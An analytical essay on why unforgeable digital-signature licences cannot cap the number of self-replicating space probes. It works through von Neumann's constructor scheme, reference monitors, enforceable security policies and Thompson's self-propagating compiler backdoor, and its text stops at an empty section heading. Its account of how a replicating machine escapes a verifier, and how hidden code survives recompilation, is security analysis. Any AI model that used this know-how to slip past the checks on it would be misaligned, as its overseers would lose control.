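# Why unforgeable signatures cannot stop a self-replicating probe from building copies that never check them

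## Self-replicating probes, digital signatures and the licence to copy

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star and builds copies of itself from local material. Each copy can then travel to a further star and do the same. Such a craft is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. The civilisation that launches the first probe (the origin) might want to control how many copies follow. It could require every copy to have a licence with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. But a machine able to build machines could build a probe that never checks for a licence, and even a perfect signature would then not limit the number of copies. No single known text makes this argument in full for probes. Its parts come from work on self-replicating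 machines, the safety of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), cryptography and the containment of modified organisms.

According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, J. D. Bernal proposed self-reproducing spacecraft forty-five years before the computer scientist Michael Arbib took up the idea in 1974. The physicist Frank Tipler made the economic case in 1980. In a passage reprinted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he argued that the launching civilisation need only build enough probes for one to succeed in copying itself in another system. Exploring the remaining stars would then cost it nothing, whereas paying for a craft at each of an enormous number of stars had looked hopelessly expensive. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) makes the same point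 about mass, since the launching civilisation has to provide material only for the initial spacecraft.

A civilisation might have reasons besides low cost to build self-replicating probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that it might need to leave its star before the star dies, want military intelligence about its neighbours, or simply want to know more. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the traces that alien technology could leave, gives a similar list and adds the use of astronomical resources. These motives are conjecture, and Tipler himself took the absence of probes in the solar system as evidence that no other civilisation exists. The question of licences arises whatever the motive, as soon as a single civilisation decides to build such a machine and worries about runaway growth. Universe Today's *Before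 we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes work in which Ellery raises this worry and proposes a cap on the number of replication cycles.

### How a machine can build a copy of itself

A self-replicating machine can build from a blueprint that leaves out the blueprint itself, as long as the machine also copies the blueprint for the new machine. A blueprint that included itself would have to contain a smaller picture of itself, which would contain a still smaller one, and so on without end. Moshe Sipper and James Reggia, in Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* (2001), compare the problem to an architect trying to draw a perfect plan of the studio in which the plan hangs. The architect can solve it by leaving the plan off the drawing and adding a photocopier. The builders put up the studio, then use its photocopier to copy the plan and hang the copy on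 the wall.

Von Neumann's design works like this. Sayama (2007), in *On Self-Replication and the Halting Problem*, sets it out in a compact notation, in which I(X) stands for the instructions for building some machine X. The design has three working parts. The first is a constructor, A, which builds X when it receives I(X):

A + I(X) → A + I(X) + X

The arrow means "produces", and whatever appears on both sides survives the process. The second part is a tape copier, B, which duplicates any instructions without carrying them out:

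B + I(X) → B + 2 I(X)

The third is a controller, C, which runs the other two in order. It gives I(X) to A and lets A build X. Then it passes I(X) to B, which makes a second copy. Finally it attaches one copy to X and separates the pair from the parent:

(A + B + C) + I(X) → {(A + B + C) + I(X)} + {X + I(X)}

So far nothing has reproduced, since X could be a drill or a telescope. Now let X be the three parts themselves, and write D for A + B + C. The last line becomes:

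D + I(D) → {D + I(D)} + {D + I(D)}

One machine with its instructions has become two. This is not circular, because A, B and C work for any X, so a designer can specify all three before choosing X.

The scheme works because the machine uses the blueprint, I(D), both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. If it used I(D) only as instructions, the child would have a constructor, a copier and a controller but no blueprint, so it could not reproduce. If it used I(D) only as data, it would produce a second blueprint but no second machine. The order of the two uses matters less than the number of copies. In Sayama's version, the constructor runs first and leaves the blueprint intact, so one copy is enough for parent and child to have a blueprint each. In von Neumann's own account, the copier runs first and makes two copies. The constructor uses up one and the child gets the other, which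 leaves the parent with none. If the copier makes three, the parent keeps one too, and both machines are complete.

Besides the three parts, a probe has engines, instruments and, in this case, a device for checking licences. Von Neumann allowed for such additions. If E is any further equipment and the blueprint describes A + B + C + E, then the child also has E, and so does the grandchild.

Tipler, in a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*, had in mind a constructor that could make any device, given materials and a program. Sayama more carefully defines a constructor as universal relative to a given set of products if it can build everything in that set. For a probe, the set must contain at least the probe, but there are good reasons to want a larger one. Tipler pointed out, as *More Recent Developments* recounts, that a general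 constructor would never become obsolete, because the origin could send it designs for new devices by radio long after launch.

Von Neumann's scheme settles the logic of self-replication but not the engineering. Hein and Baxter note that the self-replicating robots built so far assemble copies from prefabricated parts. A probe would not find such parts on an asteroid. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, is more hopeful, citing 3D-printed electric motors and a plan to print computing circuits from similar materials. Printing a motor is far from building a factory that makes all its own parts, but the argument about licences does not depend on when such a factory is built.

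### What a digital signature is

A digital signature is a string of digits that shows that the holder of a particular secret approved a particular message. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea in 1976. The standard account of what it means for a signature to be secure comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. A scheme consists of three operations:

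1. **Make keys.** The signer picks a security parameter k, which governs how long the keys are, and runs a randomised procedure that produces two matching numbers, a public key and a secret signing key.
2. **Sign.** From a message m and the signing key, a second procedure computes a signature s.
3. **Verify.** From m, s and the public key, a third procedure returns "valid" or "invalid".

The origin keeps the signing key at home and can give the public key to everyone, including its enemies. The public key lets them check signatures but does not help them make one. Because a signature depends on the message, nobody can transfer it from one message to another, as one might with a signature in ink.

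A signature scheme is unforgeable if nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature on a message the signer has not signed, even after choosing other messages and seeing the signer's valid signatures on them. Goldwasser and colleagues justify letting the forger choose messages with the example of a notary, who must sign more or less any document people bring in, and whose signature should still be safe from forgery.

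The exact version is a game. The attacker receives the public key and asks for signatures on messages m₁, m₂, …, m_q, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on those before it. The attacker then puts forward a message m\* with a signature s\*, and wins if s\* passes verification and m\* is not among the messages the signer has already signed. The new message may be gibberish; a single one is enough. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every attacker whose computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in k, and for every polynomial p,

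Pr[attacker wins] < 1/p(k)

once k is large enough. The chance of a forgery therefore shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or 1/k¹⁰⁰ as the keys grow longer. It never reaches zero, because an attacker can always guess, but the signer can make it as small as anyone could care about.

Such guarantees usually rest on an assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that anyone with a general method for forging signatures in their scheme could use it to factor very large numbers, so the scheme is secure if factoring such numbers is hard. An origin might use a better or worse scheme, but assuming that its signatures are never broken does not weaken the argument about probes.

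The definition does not count a second use of a genuine signature as forgery, which matters a good deal for licences. Goldwasser and colleagues compare such reuse to passing around an authentic handwritten signature. Protection against it therefore has to come from what the message contains and from a record of which messages a probe has already used.

### The licence and the verifier

Suppose the origin signed the message "copying permitted" and sent it to a probe. The probe could present that message before every copy it ever made, its descendants could do likewise, and the signature would be valid each time. A useful licence has to be narrower. It is a message from the origin that permits one stated act of copying, and it needs at least these contents:

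- the serial number of the probe that may copy;
- the number of copies, with a serial number for each child;
- a fingerprint of the blueprint that the probe may use.

The fingerprint can be a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole blueprint so that nobody can feasibly find a different blueprint with the same string. Parent and child carry identical blueprints, so the child's serial number has to come from the licence. Without some mark from outside the blueprint, a licence could not distinguish between the two machines.

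The verifier checks all this. It is part of the extra equipment E in von Neumann's scheme, and it runs after a licence arrives and before the controller first instructs the constructor. It holds the public key, which the blueprint also contains so that every child's verifier can check the origin's signatures. No part of the probe holds the signing key.

A licence can reach the probe in two ways. The origin can sign it before launch and send it with the probe, which means deciding years or millennia ahead how many copies to allow. Or the origin can transmit it later, which leaves the decision open but makes the probe wait for the licence to arrive.

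*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a fusion-powered craft of about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, that would reach Barnard's Star, some six light years away, in roughly half a century. It would orbit a moon of a gas giant and land a 443-tonne package, which would grow into an automated factory over 500 years. The factory would then build one new probe every 500 years, with fuel mined from the gas giant's atmosphere. Freitas meant the design to show that such a probe is plausible rather than to provide a set of plans. A request from Barnard's Star to the origin and its reply would take about twelve years, a small delay compared with the 500 years needed to build each probe. From a star a thousand light years away, the exchange would take two thousand years, four times as long as building a probe.

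A probe on this pattern will serve as the example throughout. Call it P. It has arrived at a star, its factory is ready, and it is to have two children, P1 and P2. Each needs its own licence, L1 and L2. (Growing the factory needs none; the licences cover only the building of new probes.) When L1 comes in, the verifier makes four checks:

1. The signature on L1 is valid under the origin's public key.
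2. The serial number of the parent in L1 is P's own.
3. The fingerprint in L1 matches the blueprint in P's memory.
4. L1 is not on P's list of used licences.

If any check fails, the controller does nothing. If all four succeed, the verifier adds L1 to the list and signals the controller to go ahead. The constructor then builds P1 from the blueprint, the copier duplicates the blueprint, and the controller installs the duplicate in P1, along with the serial number from L1. P1 leaves with its own verifier and will need licences made out to P1 at its destination. The factory at the first star is free again, but L1 will fail the fourth check if it is presented a second time. The verifier sends no signal until L2 arrives, so in a probe that works as the origin designed it, the constructor does not start on P2 before then.

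## What a signature proves and what it does not enforce

P's wait for its second licence involves authenticity, authorisation and enforcement, which are easy to confuse. A licence is authentic if the origin issued it, and it authorises an act if it covers that act. Enforcement means that the act fails without such a licence. An authentic licence can still not cover the act, and a machine can go ahead with an act that no licence covers.

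The signature check, one of the verifier's four checks, establishes authenticity. Its security is mathematical, since nobody without the signing key can feasibly make a signature that passes. The other three checks, on the serial number, the fingerprint and the list of used licences, establish authorisation and depend on a rule that the origin wrote. Without the list, P could use L1 again, and the signature would still be valid. Enforcement happens after the four checks and depends on how P works as a machine. The controller does nothing when a check fails, and the constructor does nothing until the controller instructs it.

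The law has long distinguished a licence to act from the ability to act. In *Thomas v Sorrell*, an English case of 1674, the plaintiff said that the defendant had sold wine without paying for a licence. Chief Justice Vaughan held that a licence "only makes an action lawful" that would otherwise be unlawful. A seller is physically able to pour wine with or without one.

Software can separate verifying a signature, deciding whether a request is allowed, and enforcing that decision. Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999), in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, describe a program that decides whether a request complies with a written policy. In one of their examples, any two of six managers can approve spending below $1,000, but a manager acting alone can approve only sums below $500. KeyNote returns "Approve" for a $550 request under two managers' keys and "Reject" for the same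 request under one manager's key, even though that key is genuine. Blaze and colleagues warn that the program calling KeyNote can disregard the result or never call KeyNote at all. That program could therefore pay out the $550 despite the rejection.

In KeyNote, a missing credential can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse, so a message lost on the network cannot permit anything dangerous. An origin would want the same property for its licences. A licence lost between stars may then prevent a copy the origin wanted, but it cannot lead to an extra one, provided that the probe acts on the verifier's result.

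### A minefield that keeps no secrets

In *Controlling a Minefield*, Chris Wellons (2008) applied public-key cryptography to machines that replicate. His example comes from *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, in which the Federation blocks a wormhole against its enemy, the Dominion, with identical, cloaked mines. When a mine is lost, its neighbours build a replacement, so a single surviving mine can rebuild the whole field. Wellons asked how the Federation could later remove the mines without letting the Dominion do the same. A plain shutdown command would not work because the Dominion could send it too. Storing a password in the mines would not work either, because the Dominion might capture one and read the password.

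Wellons's first solution uses two very large prime numbers. The Federation multiplies them and stores only the product in the mines. To shut the minefield down, it broadcasts the two primes. Each mine multiplies any pair of numbers it receives and switches off if the result equals the stored product. If the primes were small, the Dominion could recover them from the product, since anyone can find 53 and 61 from 3,233 in a few minutes. Wellons assumes that nobody can do this with primes of 1,024 bits, about 300 digits each. As he words the test, though, the Dominion could pass it by broadcasting the stored product and the number 1, so the mines would also have to refuse 1.

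A pair of primes works only once, because broadcasting them gives them away. Wellons uses signatures for orders that the Federation may want to repeat, such as making the field denser. The Federation signs each command together with the time, and perhaps a unique number. Each mine holds the public key and checks the signature before it acts. The Dominion can record a command and send it again, but the old timestamp makes the recording useless. An order to make the field denser is in effect a licence to copy, and the timestamp serves the same purpose as P's list of used licences. Wellons points out that criminals already use this method to control botnets, which are networks of infected computers. A researcher can take a botnet's software apart without learning how to command it.

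So a captured mine does not help the Dominion forge a command. But the scheme works only on mines that still run the code that checks commands and obeys them. Suppose one mine, M, has different code and does not respond to a valid shutdown command. When the Federation broadcasts the command, every other mine switches off, and M then rebuilds the field from copies of itself. Nobody has forged anything, but the field's ability to repair itself, which stopped the Dominion from clearing it, now stops the Federation too. Wellons's scheme prevents an enemy from giving orders to the mines, as he intended, but it cannot make a mine obey.

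A licence to copy is safer than a shutdown command when the radio is blocked, provided the probe waits for the licence. The mines keep replicating because no stop message can reach them, while P builds no new probe because it is still waiting for a message.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has a standard account of what a check needs to enforce anything. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a panel's advice to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried mainly about malicious users who have legitimate access and write programs to get round the machine's controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) lists three separate needs: control over who gets into the system, a record of what each user may do, and control over what programs do as they run. These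 correspond roughly to authenticity, authorisation and enforcement.

To control running programs, the panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the request has to go through the monitor. The monitor looks it up in a table, which has users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. It lets the request through only if the table allows it. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this:

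- It must run every time, with no way round it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a real system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, failed these requirements. The hardware confined a user's program to its own part of the memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not run every time. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. It was also not safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

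The US government's current catalogue of security controls still includes these conditions, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, although none of the catalogue's standard baselines requires them. SPARTA's *AC-25*, an entry in a catalogue of security measures for space systems, adds a sample requirement that a spacecraft have a reference monitor. Unlike an ordinary spacecraft, P can build another spacecraft, which makes each condition harder to meet.

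One requirement is that the check run every time. P's controller consults the verifier before it tells the constructor to build a probe, but the constructor also does a great deal of work to grow the factory, which needs no licence. If it made tanks, an engine and a computer as factory equipment and then bolted them together, it would have built a probe without being told to build one. The origin could prevent this by sending every instruction through the verifier, which would then have to recognise a probe from its parts. Even then, the verifier would control only what P builds. Anderson's monitor does not have this limitation, because the programs it governs run inside one computer and cannot assemble a second computer that lacks a monitor.

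P's verifier does worse on tampering. Anderson counts alteration by hand as well as by program, and says that either leaves no basis for certifying the system. P's factory can make and install every part of a probe, including a verifier, so it presumably has the tools to remove one. Anderson left physical protection out of the reference monitor and assumed that the computer's owner would provide it, along with hardware that works properly or tolerates faults. The Air Force could lock the computer room and post a guard, but there is nobody at Barnard's Star to guard a probe. A tamper-resistant chip might protect the verifier until the factory found a way to defeat it.

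The verifier alone is easily small enough to test fully, since its four checks are a tiny job compared with running GCOS. But Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and must also be tamper-proof and fully testable. If the constructor can build without calling the verifier, then the constructor and everything that can instruct it belong to that apparatus, and the origin would have to show that a whole automated factory works correctly.

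### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the limits of monitors that watch a system step by step and stop it when its next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can consider what the system has done so far, but not what it will do later or might have done instead.

Write σ for a run of the target, which is a finite or endless sequence of steps, and σ[..i] for the first i steps of that run. Let OK(σ) mean that the run obeys the rule. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule has three features:

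1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If a finite run τ breaks the rule, so does every continuation of τ. In symbols, not OK(τ) implies not OK(τσ) for every σ.
3. A run that breaks the rule has already broken it after some finite number of steps. In symbols, not OK(σ) implies not OK(σ[..i]) for some i.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens at any stage of an acceptable run (Basin et al., 2012).

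The licence rule is a safety property. If the constructor starts building a new probe without an unused licence for it, the violation happens at a definite step in a single run, and nothing P does afterwards can undo it. A rule that P must eventually build every probe it has a licence for would not be a safety property, because no finite period of idleness would break it. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it cannot guarantee that the seller serves that customer.

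A monitor for the licence rule needs only two states, plus a list of used licences. It starts in "locked". A valid, unused licence moves it to "open", and the start of a build moves it back to "locked". The "locked" state has no transition for the start of a build, so if a build is about to begin in that state, the monitor halts the machine. Schneider calls this kind of device a security automaton.

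Enforcing a signature check depends heavily on what counts as the start of a build. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, some of which may lie deep inside the system. The origin would likewise have to identify every series of factory jobs that ends in a probe.

A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property, because it needs enough control over the target to stop it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, which no monitor can enforce because it cannot stop time. Basin and colleagues build this into the theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. P's verifier can prevent P's constructor from starting if the connections between them are right. Once P1 has left for another star, P's verifier cannot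 prevent what P1 builds and probably cannot observe it.

The monitor must also be isolated from the target, so that the target cannot rewrite the monitor's state or rules. Every new target needs its own monitor. In Schneider's scheme, creating the target also creates its monitor, which is easy when both are programs on one computer. A parent probe's constructor builds both the child and the child's verifier, so P1 has a monitor only if P built one. The fingerprint in L1 helps because it ties the licence to a blueprint that includes a verifier. But P's verifier compares the fingerprint with the blueprint in P's memory and does not inspect the finished machine.

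### Breaking a lock and building a door without one

The cryptographer Adi Shamir has long held that attackers will bypass cryptography rather than break it, and he repeated this at a conference in 2015, according to Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’*. A self-replicating probe can bypass signatures without forging any by building copies that never check them.

An unforgeable signature scheme makes it almost impossible for a forger to get a working verifier to accept a licence that the origin never issued. But building a probe in which nothing waits for a licence is like building a door without a lock. The builder submits no message or signature, so the proof that forgers almost always lose doesn't apply. The origin could double the length of its keys and make forgery far harder still, but a constructor would need no extra time, material or skill to build P2 without a verifier,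 and would have one part fewer to make.

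## The argument premise by premise

The argument that licences cannot limit the number of self-replicating probes has five premises:

1. A probe's constructor can build any machine that its tools and materials allow and for which it has a description.
2. A probe without a verifier is such a machine, and is no harder to build than a probe with one.
3. The probe can obtain a description of a probe without a verifier.
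4. At some point a constructor starts work from that description, despite the parent's verifier.
5. The descendants of the resulting copy also lack a verifier.

If all five premises are true, the number of licences the origin issues does not limit the number of probes. None of the premises involves forging a signature.

The closest published version of this argument is about factories on Earth. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a factory the size of a microwave oven that would build products from molecular parts. It would build only designs signed by a central library, and it could duplicate itself with the same restriction. Phoenix and Treder warned that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it, but they still thought the controls could be virtually unbreakable. One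 safeguard was a permanent network connection that would let each factory report tampering as it happened, whereas a report from a probe at Barnard's Star would take six years to reach the origin.

### The argument in von Neumann's notation

Let V be the verifier, including whatever makes the controller wait for its signal, and let R be the remaining equipment, such as engines and instruments. D is still the constructor, copier and controller. The example probe P is then D + V + R, and its blueprint is I(D + V + R). With a licence L, it copies itself like this:

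(D + V + R) + I(D + V + R) + L → {(D + V + R) + I(D + V + R)} + {(D + V + R) + I(D + V + R)}

L does not appear on the right because the verifier has put it on the list of used licences. Now give P a blueprint that omits V:

(D + V + R) + I(D + R) → {(D + V + R) + I(D + R)} + {(D + R) + I(D + R)}

This is von Neumann's general formula with D + R as the machine to build. By premises 1 and 2, the constructor is capable of building it. The shorter description has to come from somewhere, which is premise 3, but P's own blueprint already describes D and R. A probe that can read and edit its blueprint need only delete the part about V. Premise 4 is that something sets the constructor to work although V has not given its signal. After that, the child copies itself with no licence:

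(D + R) + I(D + R) → {(D + R) + I(D + R)} + {(D + R) + I(D + R)}

The child's blueprint has no V in it, so neither do the grandchildren, as premise 5 requires.

V has to include the waiting as well as the checking. If the new blueprint left out the checking circuits but kept a controller that waits for their signal, the child would wait forever and have no descendants. Von Neumann made a similar distinction in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He said that arbitrary changes to a self-reproducing machine are usually lethal, but that a change in the description of its extra equipment is not. The mutant still reproduces, with different equipment. The verifier is extra equipment in this sense. A blueprint could replace it with a wire that always carries the go-ahead signal, and the child would be an unverified copy, meaning a working probe with no verifier or with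 one that blocks nothing.

### One failure of the gate

A serious objection to premise 4 is that a parent with a working verifier will not start on an unverified copy. The objection amounts to a proof. The origin's first probe has a working verifier, so it builds only from a blueprint whose fingerprint the origin has signed, and every such blueprint includes a verifier. If the constructor follows the blueprint correctly, the child has a working verifier too, and the same reasoning applies to every later generation. As long as nothing goes wrong, no unverified copy exists, and the number of probes never exceeds the number of licences plus one.

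But every generation in the proof relies on the one before, so a single failure can invalidate it permanently. If someone forged a licence for P, P would build one extra child, which would have a verifier and need its own licence. The forger would have to produce another licence for each further copy. A gate that fails while P is using its ordinary blueprint does no more harm than that, since the extra child again has a verifier. But if the gate fails while the constructor has the description without V, the result is a line of probes that never need a licence. Unforgeable signatures protect the origin against forged licences, which are the smaller danger.

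How likely is a single failure? Suppose the damaging kind happens with probability p each time a probe makes a copy. Over n copies, the chance that it never happens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) puts the number of copies needed to explore the galaxy at about 100 billion, roughly one per star. If the gate failed once in 100 billion copies on average, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a gate that failed only once in ten trillion copies.

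That standard is demanding, but perhaps not hopeless. Three verifiers that failed independently, each once in 100,000 copies, would all fail together once in 10¹⁵ copies. Across the galaxy's 100 billion copies, the risk would then be about one in ten thousand. The 2011 paper is also optimistic, because 100 billion is small compared with the equivalent figure in biology, where cancers are fairly rare, and because engineers can design restrictions that evolution never had. But the three verifiers would fail independently only in some kinds of accident. The same constructor builds all three from the same blueprint, so one error in the blueprint could omit them all.

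An unverified copy might also perish before it had many descendants. Ellery notes that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Suppose each unverified probe builds two children, and each child has a chance s of surviving to build two of its own. Let q be the chance that the line from one such probe eventually dies out. Both children's lines have to end, and a child's line ends if the child fails or if it survives and its own descendants die out. So

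q = (1 − s + sq)²

When s is more than one half, the line dies out with probability q = ((1 − s)/s)², which is 1.2% for s = 0.9 and 44% for s = 0.6. When s is one half or less, the line is certain to die out. One failure is therefore enough to remove the limit, though it does not guarantee runaway growth. A civilisation that wanted its probes to explore the galaxy would presumably have made them reliable, and the unverified copies would be about as reliable as the rest.

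### Signing the child's fingerprint

If P deletes V from its blueprint, the fingerprint in the licence no longer matches the blueprint, and the verifier does not signal the constructor to start. But any failure that lets the constructor start without that signal also bypasses the fingerprint check, and the unverified child has nothing to repeat it.

Suppose instead that the constructor works from the approved blueprint but leaves out the verifier, or fits it badly. The child then has the right description and the wrong body:

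(D + R) + I(D + V + R) → {(D + R) + I(D + V + R)} + {(D + V + R) + I(D + V + R)}

This child can build any number of grandchildren without a licence, but each grandchild has a verifier. The fingerprint helps here by keeping the defect out of the blueprint and so out of later generations. But nothing in the child checks the blueprint any more, so the protection lasts only while the blueprint stays unchanged. If the blueprint ever loses V, premise 5 holds after all.

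The origin could instead sign a fingerprint of the finished child. P would measure the machine it had built, compare the measurements with the signed values, and launch the child only if they matched. But no two machines are identical, and a cryptographic fingerprint changes completely when one digit of its input changes. According to *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), tools cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, so a child can depart from its blueprint even if its software is unchanged. The inspection would therefore need tolerances, and a disabled verifier might fall within them. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a page about detecting hidden code, David A. Wheeler considers equality tests fundamentally harder for hardware than for software, and notes that sabotaging a chip can take as little as one extra logic gate. He also cites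 an X-ray method that might one day map an entire chip without damaging it, so a good inspection may be possible. However, the inspecting device would be another part of P, and it would have to work every time. A signed fingerprint adds a second check, which makes failure rarer, but premise 4 needs only one occasion on which both checks fail.

### Must the constructor be general?

Premise 1 is weaker than the claim that a probe can build anything. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann imagined a constructor in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Given a description, it assembles those parts into any machine they can form. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) attributes a weaker definition to him, in which the constructor need only be able to build every machine in its own factory, including itself, when the materials are available.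 That is nearly enough for the argument, because P's factory already makes every machine in an unverified copy. The constructor must also be able to put its factory's machines together with one left out.

A replicator might lack even that ability. Its factory could be built to carry out one fixed sequence of operations that can only produce a probe with a verifier. Premise 1 would then be false. But such a factory would be too inflexible to build the new devices whose designs Tipler wanted to send by radio, and it might struggle with an asteroid whose ores differed from those its designers expected. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) cites arguments that any practically useful replicator would need considerable computing power and significant manufacturing capability.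 An origin could program a flexible factory to make only approved things, but its tools could still make an unverified copy. The program would be one more gate, and premise 4 covers how reliable it would be.

Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler made the best-known case for limited machines in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004). When Drexler introduced the idea of molecular manufacturing in the 1980s, he emphasized tiny self-replicating machines, and readers worried that these might run out of control. In the abstract, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argue that nanotechnology doesn't need such machines. Factories full of fixed tools could expand production just as well, without being able to move about, use natural resources or mutate incrementally. The accompanying press release compares a machine taken out of such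 a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

This is a good argument about factories on Earth, where people can deliver refined materials and carry the products away, but it does not transfer well to probes. A probe has to move and use natural resources, two of the three abilities that Phoenix and Drexler would leave out. An origin could follow their advice by launching ordinary probes from a factory at home, but it would lose the saving that made self-replication attractive.

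Limited machines can also be better at copying themselves than more capable ones. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary factories with the same range of products. One makes tiny building blocks from acetylene and assembles them. The other buys the blocks in cassettes and only assembles them, which takes perhaps a tenth of the machinery. The second factory could probably copy itself, because it could be made of the same blocks. The first would need about a hundred times as much machinery to do so. An origin therefore cannot make a probe safe just by making it less capable. It has to prevent the probe from making unverified copies, which are almost identical to the copies it wants.

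### Thompson's compiler

An origin could instead build a constructor that receives a description without a verifier and adds one anyway. Software offers a precedent. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to hide code in this loop. He began with a program that prints its own text and pointed out that it can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which it reproduces along with itself. He then altered the C compiler of the Unix operating system to recognise two programs:

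- When it translated the login program, it added a secret password that would let Thompson in as any user.
- When it translated the compiler, it added the code for both alterations.

Once Thompson had compiled this version, he could delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler got another altered compiler.

Cox obtained and ran Thompson's original code (*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, 2023). The code has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script, and recognises its targets by matching exact text. An unaltered compiler turned the compiler's source into a file of 10,724 bytes, while the altered one produced 12,918 bytes from the same source.

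The equivalent for a probe is a constructor, A\*, that follows two rules:

A\* + I(X) → A\* + I(X) + X, if X contains no constructor

A\* + I(X) → A\* + I(X) + X\*, if X contains a constructor

Here X\* is X with a verifier added and with another A\* in place of its constructor. Write D\* for A\* + B + C, and give the probe the blueprint that omits V:

(D\* + V + R) + I(D + R) → {(D\* + V + R) + I(D + R)} + {(D\* + V + R) + I(D + R)}

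The blueprint leaves out the verifier, but every descendant has one because the constructor does not always build what the blueprint specifies. Premise 1 is therefore false of this constructor, so premise 5 fails too. An origin could use the method to preserve a check, although Thompson used it to get past one.

The weak point is that A\* has to recognise a constructor even if its design is unfamiliar or it arrives as a series of harmless-looking jobs. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note a similar problem in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, where large changes to a compiler's source could stop hidden code like Thompson's from spreading because the compiler would no longer recognise itself. No general test can always tell whether a program copies itself. In Cohen's proof, which Sayama recounts, a program runs the proposed test on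 itself and copies itself only if the answer is no, so the test is wrong about that program. Sayama adds that if a universal constructor is also a universal computer, no general procedure can determine what it will eventually produce. A cautious A\* could fit a verifier to anything doubtful, but it would have to work out where to connect the verifier so that an unfamiliar controller waited for its result.

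Malka and colleagues avoided the recognition problem in software by hiding their code in strip, a utility that trims finished programs without reading their source code. They then built a complete installer for NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system. Of the 3,791 programs they could test from the command line, 3,790 carried the hidden code. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip the trimming step. A probe's factory could likewise have a final station that fits a verifier to every finished machine, whatever its design. But a copy that skipped that station, as Firefox skipped trimming, would leave the factory without a verifier.

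A second builder would defeat A\* as well. Wheeler's method for exposing code like Thompson's uses an independent compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it bit for bit. Malka and colleagues warn that the comparison proves nothing about a tampered tool that both builds share. But a factory could get rid of A\* without proving anything. It could use simple tools to make a plain constructor that A\* failed to recognise, and that constructor would build D + R exactly as described. It could also remove the verifier after A\* had fitted it.

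The history of Thompson's code suggests that such an inheritance can also end by accident. According to Cox, a group at Bell Labs took a copy of the altered compiler, which had a bug that made it grow each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and ended up with a clean compiler. By Thompson's account, they stopped the alteration from being passed on without finding out what it was.

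### Which premise each reply denies

One can deny premise 1, that the constructor builds whatever it has a description for, by proposing a fixed factory or a constructor that adds verifiers. One can deny premise 2, that an unverified probe is within reach and no harder to build, by proposing to build the check into parts the probe cannot do without, or to make every copy depend on parts or signals that only the origin can supply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes robotic arms that multiply in the pattern 1, 2, 4, 8 but need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, and it rates the arrangement as very safe for that reason.

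Encrypting the blueprint is an attempt to deny premise 3, that the probe can obtain the description it needs. Two other proposals deny premise 4. With error-proof copying, the constructor would never start on the wrong description by accident, and a probe whose goals include keeping the check would never start on it deliberately. Enforcement by others is compatible with all five premises, because it would limit the number of probes by means other than licences, such as destroying the unverified ones.

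## How a copy could come to lack the check

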